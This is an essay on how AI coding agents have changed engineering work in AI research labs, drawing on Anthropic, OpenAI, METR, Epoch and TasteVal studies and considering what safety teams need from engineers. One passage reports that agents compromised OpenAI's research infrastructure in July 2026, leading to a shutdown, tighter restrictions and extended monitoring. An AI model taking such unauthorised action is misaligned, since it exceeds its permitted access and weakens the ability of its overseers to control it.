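In *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), AI researchers said that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They expected coding to be automated first, by better assistants and then by autonomous agents. If they were right, the shortage of engineers that Jones described could end without anyone training more engineers.

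The part about coding has largely come true at the big laboratories. *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), published in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reported that the vast majority of people he met there now coded entirely through AI systems. It is harder to establish how much engineering work this leaves for people.

### How much code the agents write

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to its codebase. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

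The amount of code is a poor measure of how much engineering gets done. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the claim in 2025. As quoted in a reader's reply, it argued that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain.

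In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticized an earlier staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

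One of Anthropic's examples is close to the work Jones was recruiting for. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little written context, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Anthropic presumably picked a success to write about, but it also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

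OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power by then. Attendance fell at the office hours several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

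More than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, among those that would take a person four to eight hours, still involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, and found that very little of the output was high-level planning.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

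In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarizes, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in early 2025 on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had substantially overestimated how much the tools would speed them up, which is a good reason to distrust the laboratories' staff surveys.

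That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI appeared to cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others wouldn't take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR called the data only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown.

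In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates.

A gap between speed and value is what one would expect if AI speeds up only part of a job. If a share p of a project's time goes on coding, and agents make that part s times as fast, the whole project becomes

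1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With half the time spent on coding and agents that make it four times as fast, the project goes 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic uses it to explain why people reviewing code have become a new bottleneck at the company.

METR also looked at the pace of a whole company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI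 caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Globaia notes that most of this came from AI helping researchers, not from agents working alone.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. The estimate also concerns progress on well-specified tasks, and the speedup in safety research may have been larger or smaller. Still, Anthropic produced eight times as much code but made perhaps twice the progress, so writing code was evidently not its only constraint. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

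### Two projects in which agents did all the engineering

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One paper, co-written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

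Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented GPUs and web access to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then graded the paper.

The agents handled the engineering. They set up and debugged their GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the problem and fixed it. The only technical obstacle people had to remove was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, nine of 11 colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

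The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own, but the agents abandoned the ambitious ones after small tests, often on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent could also ask a second AI to review its drafts, and in about fifteen rounds of revision the reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

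Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The finding about engineering is less open to bias than the grades, since whether an experiment ran doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste.

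In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) reached a similar conclusion for Epoch AI. They tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, which had never seen the human method, ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

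This was a hard test, because few human engineers or researchers could match a chosen published innovation on demand. It shows that agents can't yet replace the people who produce new methods, but a typical engineer's job doesn't require inventing them. Epoch also tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

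### Agents that choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a reason to doubt a conclusion one might draw from these two studies, that AI is taking over the engineering while people keep choosing the experiments. In this study, one fixed coding agent, Opus 4.8, wrote all the code and ran all the experiments. The "researcher", either an AI model or a human expert, could only describe an experiment in words, read the results and decide what to try next.

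Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published an example they didn't use. In it, a researcher has a pool of about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small model. The model should predict good text in all nine languages as accurately as possible, but the pool holds about 100 times as much Chinese as Zulu. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share with no filtering. The researcher might then filter out spam, repeat the scarce Zulu documents or change the order of the text.

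Every attempt had 40 hours on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, assigned at least two to each task and used the best human attempt as the standard. They then compared how much computing each side needed:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours, at the same score

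A model's multiplier is 2 if it reached in 20 hours a score that the best expert took all 40 hours to reach. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the GPU, while a human run cost $9,123.

This is real evidence that humans won't remain the only ones choosing experiments, at least once someone has defined the problem and a way to score the answer. Engineers who lose routine work to agents therefore can't count on moving into experiment design, which matters for the training programs too.

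*TasteVal* is limited as evidence about safety research because it doesn't test whether anyone can pick a problem worth solving. It also gave the models a score soon after each experiment, which researchers studying a new kind of misbehavior often don't get. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from the models on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant.

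A comparison with the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that the score does matter. They rejected the papers Opus 4.8 wrote, but the model had a multiplier of 0.84 on *TasteVal*, not far behind the best human experts. So the same model could improve a score efficiently and still fail to decide what would count as an answer.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas and found that none of 540 final submissions by models contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this is better evidence about the tasks than about a human advantage. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, people were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment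 with a different random seed. In Nief and colleagues' study of subliminal learning, not repeating experiments this way could have led to the wrong conclusion about which settings mattered.

To test models' judgment on safety research, Anthropic had experienced safety researchers compare pairs of research proposals and kept 92 comparisons. It estimates that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

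In another Anthropic project, agents worked on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models.

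### The team with faster engineers

The invented team had 12 experiments worth running each month and four engineers who ran two each. If agents doubled every engineer's speed, the team could run 16 experiments a month, but only 12 would be worth running. Ideas would then be the bottleneck. A fifth engineer would add nothing, and one of the four could leave without reducing the team's output.

The result changes if 30 experiments are waiting.

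| Experiments worth running | Engineers | Experiments each can run | Experiments run | What one more engineer adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 30 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 30 | 7 | 4 | 28 | 2 |
| 30 | 8 | 4 | 30 | 0 |

AI coding agents could make engineers redundant or more valuable, depending on how much worthwhile work is waiting. Suppose a team has four engineers, and agents let each of them run four experiments a month instead of two. If the team has plenty of ideas to test, a fifth engineer would also add four experiments a month instead of two, so agents would have doubled the value of hiring one.

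The large laboratories seem to have a lot of work waiting to be done. Their safety teams told MATS in early 2024 that they had a backlog of experiments, and Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than it can pursue. Faster work can also add to the list, because an experiment that wasn't worth two weeks of an engineer's time may be worth two days. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic counts this among the work that otherwise wouldn't have happened.

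A smaller safety group that follows one founder's research program may be closer to the case with 12 ideas. It could use agents to carry out its plans with its current staff. A new research direction could then help it more than another engineer would.

The table assumes that each of the team's two leads can supervise five engineers, however much they produce. But if the leads have to check every experiment, faster engineers give them more to check. Suppose each lead can check only ten experiments a month, the number that five engineers produced before. Together the leads can check 20, so a fifth engineer is useful but a sixth isn't, even with 30 experiments waiting. In that case, agents would have made the shortage of supervisors worse. The example also leaves out the limit on computing power, which OpenAI expects to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

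All of these limits could change, though. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from speeding up further over the next year. If models also suggest good experiments, as they did in *TasteVal*, a lack of ideas may not hold a team back for long.

### Why senior engineers may gain and juniors lose

Someone has to notice when an agent has built the wrong thing. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 thought senior engineers did this much better than juniors. OpenAI's figures on interventions suggest that longer tasks still need a person who can tell when to step in. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code, but the company estimates that this review would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

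Agents also create engineering work because they are dangerous to run. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with many more restrictions. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened those environments and extended its monitoring. Its teams had to rebuild their workflows to fit the changes. This safety work calls for people who understand security and large computing systems, although OpenAI doesn't say how much of it agents did.

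Junior engineers are more at risk, because agents are best at running experiments that someone else has specified. Anthropic repeatedly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, but the comparison with a person holds for this task. All 24 experts in *TasteVal* ran their experiments without a human engineer. A research lead who can work that way has less reason to take on a junior engineer.

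A beginner with a broken script can now ask an agent instead of a busy colleague, which may be why attendance at OpenAI's office hours fell. If juniors need less help, a senior researcher could supervise more of them, which would ease the shortage that employers complain about. The employers still expected to need fewer juniors. They may be right about their own needs, but if every employer stops hiring beginners, the field will have fewer senior engineers later.

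The advantage of senior engineers may not last either. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is about as good now. The company expects it to be better within a year. If it is, accepting an agent's code without question will do less harm, and spotting bad design will be a less valuable skill. In a reply to a reader, Import AI suggested that people will put more effort into whatever AI can't yet do, but this won't help engineers if the remaining work is choosing research problems.

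AI coding agents had shown little effect on the general job market by early 2026. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that advertisements for software engineers on the job site Indeed were rising, and that METR's Joel Becker thought coders had a future for at least a while. Becker also warned that such statistics lag by some months. The statistics also cover the whole software industry, where few jobs resemble a research engineer's.

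### What safety teams want now

Safety teams have published little about how agents have changed what they look for in engineers. In a comment on the MATS interviews, John Teichman wrote that laboratories still want people who run experiments quickly, but admit that AI will largely replace those skills in a few years. MATS also reported that employers suggested fellowships let people practice on large shared codebases. Both suggest demand for engineers with more judgment and wider experience, though the interviews date from late 2025, before most of the models in these studies existed.

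The clearest request for engineers is still the job notice that Anthropic's interpretability team had online in 2026, which set a minimum of 5 to 10 years' experience. Claude writes most of the company's code, yet the team was still seeking senior engineers, so agents have evidently not removed the need for them there. But this team's needs may be unusual even among safety teams.

A newcomer who can already program would take at least five years to gain the experience Anthropic asks for. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and expects such a system could also do safety research.
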